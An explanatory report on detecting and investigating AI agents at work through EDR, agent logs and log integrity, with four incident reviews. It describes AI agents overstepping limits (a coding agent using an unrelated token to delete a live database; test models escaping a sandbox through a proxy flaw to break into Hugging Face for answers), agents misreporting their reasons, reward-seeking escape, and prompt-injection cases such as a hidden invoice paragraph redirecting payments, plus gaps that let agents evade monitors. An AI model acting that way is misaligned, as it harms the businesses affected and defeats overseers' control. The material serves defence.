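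Uber's experience suggests that security teams may have to tolerate many false alerts. Li and colleagues report that Uber's analysts judged 49 per cent of the alerts from Li and colleagues' system to be false. Another 17 per cent correctly detected activity that was harmless, mostly by Uber's own security testers. The remaining 34 per cent were genuine problems, most often exposed credentials.

CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, reports a similar change in its customers' alerts. Its *AIDR* (2026) says agents trigger possible detections at 2.5 times the rate of people on the computers CrowdStrike monitors. The report gives no counts and doesn't explain whether the rate is per computer, per user or overall, so the figure can't replace the invented 100 in the calculation.

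### Exempting known agents

One remedy is to exempt known agents from the rule. The Hacker News, reporting on the Sophos study in July, suggests exempting processes started by a named agent, actions inside the agent's working folder or downloads from reputable sites. In the example, exempting every action by a known agent would remove all 100 agent alerts and bring the share of real alerts back to about 26 per cent.

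The exemption also covers an agent that an attacker has misled. Suppose a different planted paragraph tells the clerk's Claude Code to copy the logins saved in her browser. The agent starts a shell, which runs a script that opens the browser's credential store. The browsing add-on might produce the same sequence of records on a developer's laptop. If an administrator exempted Claude Code after a week of annoying alerts, the rule no longer stops the theft.

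You can't detect this mistake from the share of remaining alerts that are real. If 0.3 of the 1.8 intrusions detected each week came through agents, the rule with the exemption would detect 1.5 and raise five false alarms. Of its alerts, 23 per cent would be real, nearly the same share as before agents arrived, but it would miss one in six of the intrusions it used to detect.

An exemption that checks only a program's name can also cover malware. In one of the impersonation cases that Sophos investigated, a file named `claude.exe` was a malware loader. EDR can also check the program's digital signature, but that wouldn't detect a misled copy of Claude Code, which is the real program and has a valid signature from Anthropic.

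It is better to exempt specific actions from detection rules than to exempt whole agents. Sophos expects to adjust some rules for known agents and leave others unchanged, because some actions are risky whoever performs them. It had already adjusted a rule, more than five years old, that detects oddly formatted commands, because agents had begun to write them. The Hacker News would also narrow the rules on repeated downloads and odd formatting, and keep those on saved credentials.

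Under this approach, a developer may be unable to use an add-on that decrypts browser data, or may have to give the agent a browser with its own logins. The manufacturer can keep the credential rules in blocking mode for everyone without losing anything, because no step of its invoice work requires an agent to open saved passwords. It can also turn off Claude Code's mode that skips permission prompts. A sandbox that keeps the agent in its own folder would prevent many of these alerts.

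Codex's ten minutes of retries also show that blocking one method doesn't necessarily end an attempt. A rule that alerts an analyst when the same agent is blocked several times in a row would catch this persistence, even if each blocked command looked minor. It would also have flagged the harmless Python download, but one alert for the whole episode is easier to handle than one for every attempt.

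### Actions inside the browser

EDR has the opposite problem with the clerk's original agent, which is a Chrome extension. When the agent clicks "Save" on a web page, it starts no program for a rule to examine. Chrome starts and stops helper processes, but it also does this when the clerk clicks.

In *Your EDR is working exactly as intended*, Padfield (2026) writes that Chrome looks like a well-behaved process to security software on the computer. The software can tell that the browser is running and connecting to the internet, but not which tab is open or what is on the page. Padfield works for Push Security, which sells browser security and gains from stressing this gap. In July, CrowdStrike, which sells EDR, similarly acknowledged in *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) that traditional endpoint controls can't see the prompt or the tool call in most workplace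 use of AI.

The records of the thief's change to the supplier's bank details therefore depend on how the agent works:

| Route | What EDR on the clerk's laptop would record |
|---|---|
| Extension in Chrome | Chrome running and connecting to its usual sites, and perhaps a downloaded PDF |
| Claude Code with a command-line tool for the accounting system | The command that edits the supplier, including the new account number if the tool takes it on the command line |
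| Claude Code with a script it wrote itself | The script starting, and its connection to the accounting system |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Nothing about the edit |

Only the second route gives the manufacturer something specific to look for, because it could write a rule that raises an alert whenever an agent runs the command for editing suppliers. With the extension, EDR would record the same events on the day of the theft as on any other Friday. A lack of alerts from her laptop would be very weak evidence that the agent had behaved properly.

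The invoice thief doesn't need a program, but EDR could still help with the extension if planted text led the agent to download one and somebody ran it. The new process would appear in the records, with Chrome or the Windows desktop as its parent.

EDR vendors are trying to extend their products into the browser. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports that CrowdStrike bought Seraphic Security, a browser security company, in January 2026. Padfield argues that Seraphic's technology mainly detects attacks on the browser's software, and that Push's extension is better at detecting phishing pages and stolen sessions. Both kinds of threat differ from an approved extension saving the wrong account number on a genuine website.

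### Finding agents that nobody registered

EDR records might also reveal agents that are missing from the company's inventory. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether behaviour alone can identify them. They wrote 12 synthetic agents in three programming languages and compared them with nine harmless workloads, such as installing software packages. They ran each five times on one Windows workstation.

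Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same kind of script as an agent, with the same shell and pattern of connections, but contacted an ordinary service instead of a language model. A rule based only on behaviour cannot distinguish them from agents.

The simpler of the two rules tested looked for a script interpreter that had a secure web connection and had started a command shell. The broader one applied the same test to any program.

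| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter, connection and shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program, connection and shell | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis' own detector | 12 | 0 |

Both rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. On the workstation, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop. Both rules missed an agent that controlled a browser without using a shell.

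Their own detector also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, using a catalogue of AI services. It treats a program that contacts a model and has started a shell as a probable agent. Its perfect score overstates how well it would work in practice. An agent counted as found if the detector caught it in most of five runs, and it caught two agents in only three. The researchers had also used some of the earlier failures to correct the detector, and they scanned within seconds of starting each agent. In production the detector scans once an hour, so it would miss a script that runs for five seconds between scans. In a test with an agent that connected only intermittently, it found the agent in 15 of 40 scans made at random moments.

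The detector ignores browsers' connections to AI services because the web proxy is meant to monitor them. It could list Claude in Chrome as an installed extension but would not record when the clerk's agent was working.

Every detector in the study also missed an agent running inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which runs Linux in a small virtual machine. This complicates the advice to run risky agents in a virtual machine, because the separation also hides their processes from the security software on the employee's laptop. The manufacturer also needs to install EDR in any virtual machine it gives an agent, and send those records to the same analysts.

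In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) says that Microsoft Defender can discover more than 20 types of agent on managed Windows and macOS computers, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. Defender also records settings such as automatic approval, and security teams can write their own alerts, for instance for when a new agent appears on an administrator's computer. Because Defender searches for named products, it would probably not list a homemade script.

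### Endpoint products that inspect an agent's steps

Newer endpoint products try to add the context that process records lack. Microsoft Defender does this through hooks, which are points where an agent lets outside software examine its work and stop the agent. Defender scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response. In audit mode it raises an alert and lets the agent continue, while in block mode it stops the action. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode to check how accurate the detections are.

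Defender might catch something that Microsoft's Prompt Shield would miss. If Claude Code extracts the text of the thief's PDF with a tool, the tool's response includes the pale paragraph, and Defender can scan it before the agent's next step. Microsoft's example is a web page with hidden text instructing the agent to send a file of secrets to an outside address. A notice that a supplier has changed banks looks much more like ordinary business text, and Microsoft publishes no detection rate for either case.

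In the preview, Microsoft supported only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, and in June it promised support for Codex and OpenClaw. The clerk's browser extension is not among them. In an independent analysis, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, Miller (2026) says the features protect "a narrow but important range" of agents and require the Plan 2 licence.

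Other vendors make broader claims. CrowdStrike (2026) says Falcon Guardian, introduced on 1 September, links a user's prompt to the agent's tool calls and every later action on the computer. It also says the product blocks agents the company hasn't authorised. Some announced parts, including a gateway for AI traffic, were not yet available. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) promotes a product that lists agents and their add-ons, rates their risk, enforces limits on them and blocks harmful actions. Neither announcement includes test results, so a buyer should run the same trial as for a CASB.

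Uber's results are more informative because Li and colleagues measured them. Their software reads the prompts, reasoning and tool calls that coding agents save on employees' MacBooks, and it has run on more than 7,200 computers. One model screens each session, and a second uses the tools' source code, a library of known attacks and company policies to investigate anything suspicious.

On 302 test tasks, the system detected 28 of 42 attacks with no false alarms. Three competing systems each detected 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. Without the first screening step, the system detected about 80 per cent of attacks, but it raised two false alarms and cost 29 per cent more per task.

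The detector raised no false alarms in 260 harmless test tasks, which is consistent with 49 per cent of its alerts being false in Uber's daily use. Attacks made up 14 per cent of the test tasks but are much rarer among Uber's 10,000 or more sessions a day. The test result is also statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent, which would produce roughly 100 false alarms a day at that volume. Axelsson's problem therefore still applies, even though the detector can read the agent's reasoning.

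Alerts also came too late to prevent some of the harm. Uber found hundreds of credentials that employees and agents had shared outside the company, often before an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a check that scans each prompt for passwords and keys before it reaches the agent. The check works because many keys have a recognisable format, and 206 of the 212 credentials it flagged were real.

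Uber's system detected all five attacks that bypassed a security control, but only one of the five that abused permissions. Five cases of each type are too few to give a reliable rate. But the clerk's login permits changes to bank details, so the thief's attack resembles the attacks that abused permissions, where the system did worst.

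## Records kept by the agent, and telling agent from employee

Uber's detector reads agent logs, the records an agent product makes of its own work. An agent log can contain the user's request, the agent's plan, each tool call with its result, and each approval or refusal. When endpoint software reports that Codex did something odd, OpenAI checks Codex's own log to find out what the user and the agent were trying to do.

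### One edit in four logs

Suppose the clerk runs Codex on her laptop, with a command-line tool for the accounting system, and the thief's invoice arrives. This arrangement leaves traces in all four kinds of log. With invented entries, the change of account number might look like this:

| Log | Entry | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting system | 10:22:31, supplier 118, account number changed from …3016 to …8852, user: the clerk | Somebody or something made the change under her login, and the old number is still on record |
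| CASB, inline | 10:22:31, POST to `books.ledger.example/suppliers/118/bank` from her laptop | The request came through her laptop, so a thief using her session elsewhere is unlikely |
| EDR | 10:22:30, command `ledger edit 118 --account …8852`, started by a shell that Codex started | Codex ran the command |
| Agent log | 10:21:48, request: "Enter this week's invoices" | She didn't ask for a change of bank details |
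| | 10:22:09, text of `invoice-2291.pdf`, with a paragraph about a new account | The new number came from the PDF |
| | 10:22:27, user approved the command | She had a chance to stop it |

If the clerk had been working with the thief and had typed the new number into her request, the first three logs would look the same. Only the agent log helps the finance manager tell a misled agent from a dishonest employee. With all four logs, he can restore the old number, search the other invoices for the thief's account and ask what the approval window showed the clerk.

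The investigator also has to match the entries. Timestamps are unreliable for this when an agent makes several changes a second, so it helps if the agent's program sends a session identifier with each request and the accounting system stores it.

The cause of a harmful action sometimes lies in an earlier session. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved its instructions to memory and recalled them later on other websites. The log of the later session would contain the harmful action but not the page that caused it, so investigators also need a record of what the agent wrote to memory and when.

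### How OpenAI uses Codex's log

Codex can export its log in OpenTelemetry, an open format for sending logs and measurements between systems, so a company can collect the log in its SIEM, the central system for security logs, alongside records from other vendors' products. The export includes prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of tool servers, and the requests that the network proxy allowed or refused.

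When an endpoint alert names Codex, an AI triage agent at OpenAI reads the original request, the tool activity, the approvals and any network blocks. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs a response. In the case Sophos described, where Codex spent ten minutes trying to download Python, Codex's log could have shown whether the developer had asked for something that needed Python.

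OpenAI gives no figures for how often its triage agent is right. Finding the decisive step in an agent's log can be difficult. Shah and Kathrotia report that, on one benchmark of failures involving several agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in 14.2 per cent of cases. A single Codex session is probably easier to analyse.

The triage agent also reads text that attackers wrote, because the log contains whatever the first agent read. The thief could add a sentence to his PDF to tell any reviewer that the finance department had authorised the change. A triage agent should not be able to close alerts or change records, and the staff who review its analysis should read the log itself when money is involved.

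### What each product lets a company collect

The clerk's choice of product largely determines whether the manufacturer could reconstruct the edit.

| Agent | What the manufacturer could collect about the edit |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, until it closed | Nothing through OpenAI's compliance export |
| ChatGPT Work | Her request and the agent's replies |
| OpenAI workspace agent | The call to the accounting connector, perhaps without the account number |
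| Codex on her laptop, company ChatGPT login | Her request and the replies from OpenAI, and the command, approval and result through OpenTelemetry |
| Codex on her laptop, API key | OpenTelemetry only |
| Claude Code or Claude Cowork | Tool calls through OpenTelemetry |
| Claude in Chrome | Her saved side-panel session |

#### Atlas and its successors

OpenAI's Compliance API lets Enterprise and Edu customers export ChatGPT records to their own security systems. *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that Atlas sent no logs to this API and did not connect to SIEM systems. OpenAI advised customers to keep regulated, confidential and production data out of Atlas, so a company that followed the advice had less to investigate.

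The ChatGPT extension for Chrome took over some of Atlas's functions. OpenAI says in its Codex documentation that it keeps no separate, complete record of the extension's actions in Chrome, and that it stores page text, screenshots and tool calls only when they become part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains how administrators can restrict sites, uploads and downloads, but it doesn't describe a log of what the agent did on a permitted site.

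The compliance logs cover Work, the ChatGPT mode for longer tasks, but omit most of what an investigator needs. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026), citing OpenAI's guidance for administrators, says the logs hold prompts and responses but not files, actions or tool calls. In its example, hidden text in a support ticket leads Work to export a customer list and email it to a stranger, and neither the export nor the email appears in the ChatGPT logs. For the invoice job, the manufacturer might find "Enter this week's invoices" followed by a reply that all 14 were done. To find the edit, it would have to search the accounting system's log.

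OpenAI logs more for workspace agents, including connector calls, reads and writes of memory, and changes to the triggers that start a run. It describes the connector data as metadata, so an administrator should check whether an entry includes the values sent, such as the new account number.

#### Codex on a laptop

Published accounts disagree about whether the compliance logs record Codex use on an employee's computer. PromptArmor, a security firm, says in *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (3 May 2026) that they do not, and quotes OpenAI: "Usage in local environments is not available".

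Five days later, OpenAI explained that its own staff must log in to Codex through ChatGPT, in the company's workspace, which makes their Codex activity available in the compliance logs. The rule also covers Codex on employees' computers. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Governance APIs* that the export includes sessions with a ChatGPT login but not those with an API key. OpenAI's *Governance* lists the exported fields and does not exclude laptops.

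Codex use on a laptop probably appears in the compliance logs if the employee signs in to the company's ChatGPT workspace. PromptArmor's quotation may describe an older system, since OpenAI added Codex usage logs to the export in December 2025 and replaced another part of it in March 2026. However, OpenAI's *Admin Setup* promises zero data retention for the command line and editor extension, which is hard to reconcile with a log that OpenAI keeps for 30 days. An administrator can check whether Codex use is logged by typing an unusual phrase into Codex and searching the next day's export for it.

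Even if the phrase turns up, the command that changed the supplier isn't among the listed fields, which are the prompt, response, user, time, model and usage data. The manufacturer therefore also needs the OpenTelemetry export. PromptArmor points out that the usual configuration file sets only defaults, which users can change during a session. Administrators can instead enforce a logging hook through settings users can't override, but Codex continues without those settings if it finds no valid copy of them. A useful check is to raise an alert whenever EDR records Codex running on a computer that has sent no agent log.

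Codex also runs in OpenAI's cloud, where there is no laptop to send telemetry. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* notes that the compliance feed is then the only source of usage data and arrives too late to block anything.

#### Claude Cowork and Claude in Chrome

Cowork is the part of Claude's desktop app that carries out office tasks. According to *Mastering Claude Co-Work*, an unofficial course from May 2026, its activity didn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API or data exports, and only OpenTelemetry could show it. CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan Without Upgrading*, from June, adds that Cowork exports the same kinds of event as Claude Code, including tool calls. For Claude Code, an administrator can deploy export settings that users can't override, and the exports omit the text of prompts unless the company chooses to include it.

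The gap in Anthropic's own logs may have since closed. The course attributed it to Cowork running only on each user's computer, but Anthropic now also offers it on the web and on phones. The unusual phrase is worth trying here too.

For Claude in Chrome, the fullest record is probably the saved session in the clerk's Claude history, which an investigator should copy before anyone deletes it. Anthropic says that its automated safety checks can see the latest screenshot and that it can keep a copy with its record of the check, but that copy is in Anthropic's records, not the manufacturer's. Changes to settings can also appear in one log and not another. For example, if an administrator allows users to import cookies into Claude's built-in browser, the change appears in the Compliance API but not as its own event in the audit log export.

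### Whose name is in the log

An agent in the clerk's session makes its edits under her name. If she says that the agent changed the supplier's account number and she didn't, the accounting log can't show whether she is telling the truth. The speed of the edit is some evidence, since a person rarely opens a record, replaces a number and saves within a second, but a slow agent would look like a person.

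John Fiske leads a group on identity risk at the Kantara Initiative, an industry body. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that he sees agents misrepresenting themselves as human users as one of the biggest risks. The clerk's agent does this without trying to deceive anyone, because her cookie is the only identity it presents.

When an agent has its own account, the log shows a name such as "invoice-agent" instead of the clerk's. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announced service accounts for automated Codex work in August 2026, each with its own roles and limited access tokens. The company still needs another record to connect the agent's name with a person. The format that Shah and Kathrotia propose records both the component that acted (the user, the model, a second agent or the surrounding software) and the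 person responsible.

The agent behind a name can also change. An entry for "invoice-agent" in October may refer to a newer model with different instructions from the one the finance manager approved in June. Fiske's group uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent gains abilities but keeps its old level of trust. OpenAI's Compliance API helps with this for workspace agents by providing each agent's full configuration and a log of every change to it.

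Even a complete log may not show who is to blame. Shah and Kathrotia cite a theoretical analysis of teams of people and agents, which found that once their combined autonomy passes a threshold and their actions influence each other in a loop, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements of accountability at once. The clerk who approved a misleading prompt and the administrator who allowed the command both contributed to the loss, so it's fairer to agree beforehand who answers for the agent than to infer it from timestamps.

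### Altered, missing and replayed records

An agent that runs commands under the clerk's account may be able to edit a log stored in her folders. Exporting each entry immediately to a system the agent can't write to prevents this. A hash chain makes later tampering visible. The logging program computes a short fingerprint of each record together with the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

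If somebody changes record 5, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint, or delete the last ten records and leave a valid, shorter chain. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, can publish fingerprints of whole batches of records on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, it detected edits, deletions and reordering, and logging took about 48 microseconds per event.

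OpenAI deletes its compliance logs after 30 days, so a customer that wants to keep them longer has to download them continuously. A supplier on 30-day payment terms might not ask about a missing payment until OpenAI has deleted the log of the session in which the agent diverted it. If an agent has memory, the company should keep the logs of the sessions that produced each stored memory for as long as the memory exists.

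Other information never enters the log. One study that Shah and Kathrotia cite replayed agent logs through a monitoring program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and partly for this reason the monitor flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. Ordinary logs also omit what happens when a session no longer fits in the model's working context and the software replaces older messages with a summary. In one test, such summaries kept on average 17 per cent of the user's constraints. The clerk might begin a batch with "never change supplier records", and the agent might lose that rule after 100 invoices. A log of messages and tool calls would contain her rule and the edit that broke it, but would not show when the agent lost the rule.

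A crash can make an agent use one approval twice. Suppose the finance manager approves one payment of €18,400, and the agent's program crashes just after sending it. When the program restarts, it finds an approved payment, requests a new token and sends the money again. Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because each attempt gets a new one. The service that issues the tokens has to store how many times each approval has been used, and the log should include that count. Investigators must also avoid counting one payment twice. OpenAI's compliance system can deliver the same event more than once, so two entries with the same event ID describe one payment, while entries with different IDs may describe two.

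Shah and Kathrotia, both at Google, built a logger that records every point where information enters or leaves the agent's context, memory or tools. They tested it on 120 harmless runs and 120 with planted faults, including replayed approvals and lost constraints.

| Log | Faults detected, of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, of 120 | Faulty step identified, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OpenTelemetry records for AI | 28 | 42 | 13 |
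| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Their logger, checks without a model | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Their logger, all checks | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The researchers chose the faults and designed the logger to record what those faults disturb, so a high score was likely. The test is better evidence of what ordinary logs omit than of how well the logger works. Codex's export may do better than the standard records in the first row because, unlike them, it includes approval decisions. Attackers could still flood the logger with events or steer the agent towards a channel that nobody logs, and Shah and Kathrotia leave both problems open.

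### What it costs to keep the logs

Text logs take little space. Their records averaged 524 bytes, so 300 invoices a month with 20 records each would need about 3 megabytes. An agent that works by looking at a screen needs far more storage, because its screenshots can't be retrieved later and the log has to keep them. A thousand steps with full screenshots can take hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes.

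Privacy is a greater concern. An agent log for invoice work would contain suppliers' account numbers, the names and addresses of sole traders, and whatever else the clerk typed or the agent opened, including any password in a file. An attacker who got into the SIEM could read all of it. Harmonic Security advises companies to log the content of prompts only after their legal, privacy and security teams approve. The logs also record more about employees than they may expect. OpenAI lets users lock a chat behind a PIN, but locked chats still appear in the employer's compliance logs.

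When a user shares a Codex chat, the software automatically removes secrets that match known patterns, but OpenAI warns that sensitive file paths, images and other content may remain.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest splitting the log. The searchable part can hold keyed hashes in place of identifiers, computed with HMAC, the function macaroons use, while the full text stays in an encrypted store that few people can open. An ordinary hash would not protect an account number well, because an attacker could hash possible numbers until one matched. With a keyed hash, only someone who holds the key can test a number. The finance manager could then search other sessions for the thief's account without opening every supplier's invoices. Hashing doesn't work for screenshots, which the company would have to crop or redact.

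Logs may also contain the agent's explanation of its actions, which can be wrong, as when agents in the *AgentTell* experiments denied leaking private information. Shah and Kathrotia have the software around the model write every record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the invoice case, the agent might explain that it changed the account number because the two companies had confirmed the change by telephone. That claim would come from the thief's PDF, and an investigator who accepted it without checking the phone records would close the case.

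## Four incidents checked against the controls

The theft through the bracket supplier's invoice is an invented example. This section checks the controls against four real incidents whose victims, vendors or investigators have published detailed accounts. In these incidents, an attacker stole an AI chatbot's access tokens, a coding agent deleted a database, a flaw let websites give instructions to a browser agent, and agents in a test at OpenAI broke into another company.

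### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot, sold by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It connects to those companies' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support messages. Drift stored the OAuth tokens used for these connections.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attacker's main aim was to collect more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service. Google told The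 Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

The chatbot did not malfunction. The attacker used the tokens from other machines, and Konthalapally points out in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that this bypassed multi-factor authentication completely. A company that connects an AI product to its records therefore depends on how well the vendor protects the tokens, even if the model behaves well.

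Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack with times given to the second. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system at 22:14 on 12 August and spent the next few days counting records and checking how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Customers had pasted secrets into their support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had used them.

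Cloudflare learned of this only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, six days after the export. Salesloft had revoked the connections on 20 August, but Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift without mentioning stolen tokens.

The attacker also tried to access Okta's Salesforce system with a stolen Drift token and failed. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the system accepted connections only from approved network addresses, which did not include the attacker's.

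### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting provider Railway. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the volume that held the live database. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

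Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to manage the company's domain names, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. Deleting the volume also deleted Railway's backups, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He doesn't say what first alerted him, but he contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

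When Crane wrote his account, Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data, but it later did recover it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The incident therefore caused a serious interruption and a great deal of manual work, but not the permanent loss that many early reports described.

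Crane says every Railway token had full power over the account. Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, but concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice clear. Even the narrower tokens seem to limit where they work, but not what they can do. PocketOS needed a token to manage domain names for its live system, and a token that worked there might still have been able to delete the live database.

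When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken a rule against destructive commands. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after the event. The deletion command, which Railway received and published, is much better evidence. Crane's account does show that the written rules failed to prevent the deletion.

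A person had already made the same kind of mistake. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a Railway user reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April with the same API call. A Railway employee answered in *Postgres volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. Railway extended it to API deletions after the PocketOS deletion.

### ShadowPrompt, March 2026

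Koi Security, which sells software for monitoring browser extensions, found a flaw in Claude in Chrome and named it ShadowPrompt. The extension accepted instructions from any web address under Anthropic's `claude.ai` domain. One of those addresses hosted another company's component, which also had a flaw. Together, the two flaws let any website a user visited send Claude an instruction as if the user had typed it.

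Claude in Chrome had more than three million users at the time. In Koi Security's demonstration, a malicious page gained lasting access to a user's Google mail, files and contacts.

Koi Security reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic fixed the extension on 15 January 2026. The other company fixed its component on 19 February. When the flaw became public in March, The Hacker News (2026) wrote that it "could have been exploited". Neither account describes an attack on a real user, and nobody appears to have published a search for earlier attacks, so a company can conclude only that no exploitation is known. Koi Security advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later.

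The attacker's text in ShadowPrompt, unlike the thief's paragraph, arrived through the channel reserved for the user. A model trained to distrust text on web pages would have had no reason to distrust it. Anthropic's published success rates for prompt injection would not reveal a flaw of this kind.

### OpenAI's test agents, July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the test's answers. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for the test. OpenAI (2026) says the models used stolen credentials in the break-in and publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Both companies' security teams noticed unusual activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several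 service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

### The table

The table gives a judgement of what each control would have done if set up carefully beforehand. "Prevented" means the harm would probably not have happened, and "limited" means it would have been smaller. "Recorded" means the control would have left useful evidence without stopping anything, and "missed" means it would neither have stopped anything nor left useful evidence. The judgements are made from the position of Drift's customers, PocketOS, an employer whose staff used Claude in Chrome, and OpenAI.

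| Incident | Narrow credentials | Site and tool limits | Separation | CASB | EDR | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Prevented | Missed | Missed | Recorded | Missed | Missed |
| PocketOS | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| ShadowPrompt | Limited | Limited | Limited | Recorded | Missed | Recorded |
| OpenAI's test agents | Limited | Missed | Limited | Missed | Recorded | Recorded |

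These judgements rely on hindsight about which token the attacker or agent used and which setting mattered. A company choosing controls in July 2025 did not know those things.

#### Narrow credentials

Okta's experience is the best evidence in the table, because its control was running when the attacker tried the token. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the same measure worked again when attackers stole tokens from another vendor, Gainsight, starting in late October, and Okta lost nothing. Before the attacks, both vendors had published the network addresses they used, so other customers could have set the same restriction. Okta sells products in this area, but it found that the failed attempts matched the details Google published.

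An address restriction might not stop a more careful attacker. This attacker had been inside Drift's cloud environment, and requests sent from there might have come from an approved address. Binding the tokens to a private key has a similar weakness, because the attacker could have stolen the key from the same place.

Narrow permissions also limited the theft of email. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker used Drift's tokens to read a very small number of Google mailboxes. The tokens worked only for mailboxes connected to Drift, so the attacker could not reach other mailboxes at the same companies.

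At PocketOS, a token that could only change domain names would not have let the agent delete a disk. In ShadowPrompt, an agent account with few permissions would have limited what a malicious page could do, but the page could still have used those permissions. OpenAI's test agents also exploited software flaws, so narrower credentials would probably have limited what they could access without stopping them.

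#### Site and tool limits

If Cursor had run PocketOS's agent in a sandbox without network access, the deletion request would have failed or waited for approval. But if the staging work needed Railway's API, an administrator would have put Railway on the list of permitted sites, and the deletion would have gone through.

A finer rule would have been hard to write. The command Abdelwahab published sent the deletion as an HTTP POST request to a general address, with the operation named inside the message. Microsoft's example rule for agents, which blocks PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, would have allowed it. A proxy would have had to read the message to block this request while allowing others.

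Limits on the Drift chatbot could not restrict an attacker who used its tokens directly. In the ShadowPrompt incident, an employer's site list might have kept Claude out of the bank, but Koi Security doesn't say whether it tested such lists. Those lists apply only to Claude, so the employee could still have opened the malicious page herself.

OpenAI had already restricted network access in its test environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy software that provided the only permitted route out, so the table marks the control as missed. A company that relies on a proxy to contain an agent has to keep the proxy updated and monitor it as closely as it monitors the agent.

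#### Separation

PocketOS had separate staging and live systems, but its files contained a token that worked on both. An agent running in its own virtual machine with only staging credentials would not have found a token for the live database. Crane also argues that a backup should never be stored on the same volume as the data it protects. An independent copy from the day before would have limited the loss to a few hours of bookings, whatever the agent did.

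A separate browser profile for the agent would have helped against ShadowPrompt because the malicious page could have used only the accounts signed in to that profile. An employee who did her own browsing elsewhere would also have been less likely to open such a page in the agent's profile.

Drift's tokens worked directly between cloud services, so separate profiles and machines at the customers would not have helped. Separation did help Salesloft. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, confirmed that Drift was separate from Salesloft's main product, and found only limited reconnaissance in the main product. But this separation did not protect the customers' tokens, which were on the Drift side.

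OpenAI describes its test environment as highly isolated and says the models used a substantial amount of computing power to find a way out. The separation therefore delayed them. A machine with no network connection would have been a stronger barrier, but OpenAI would have had to copy every software package the tests needed onto it.

#### Cloud access security brokers

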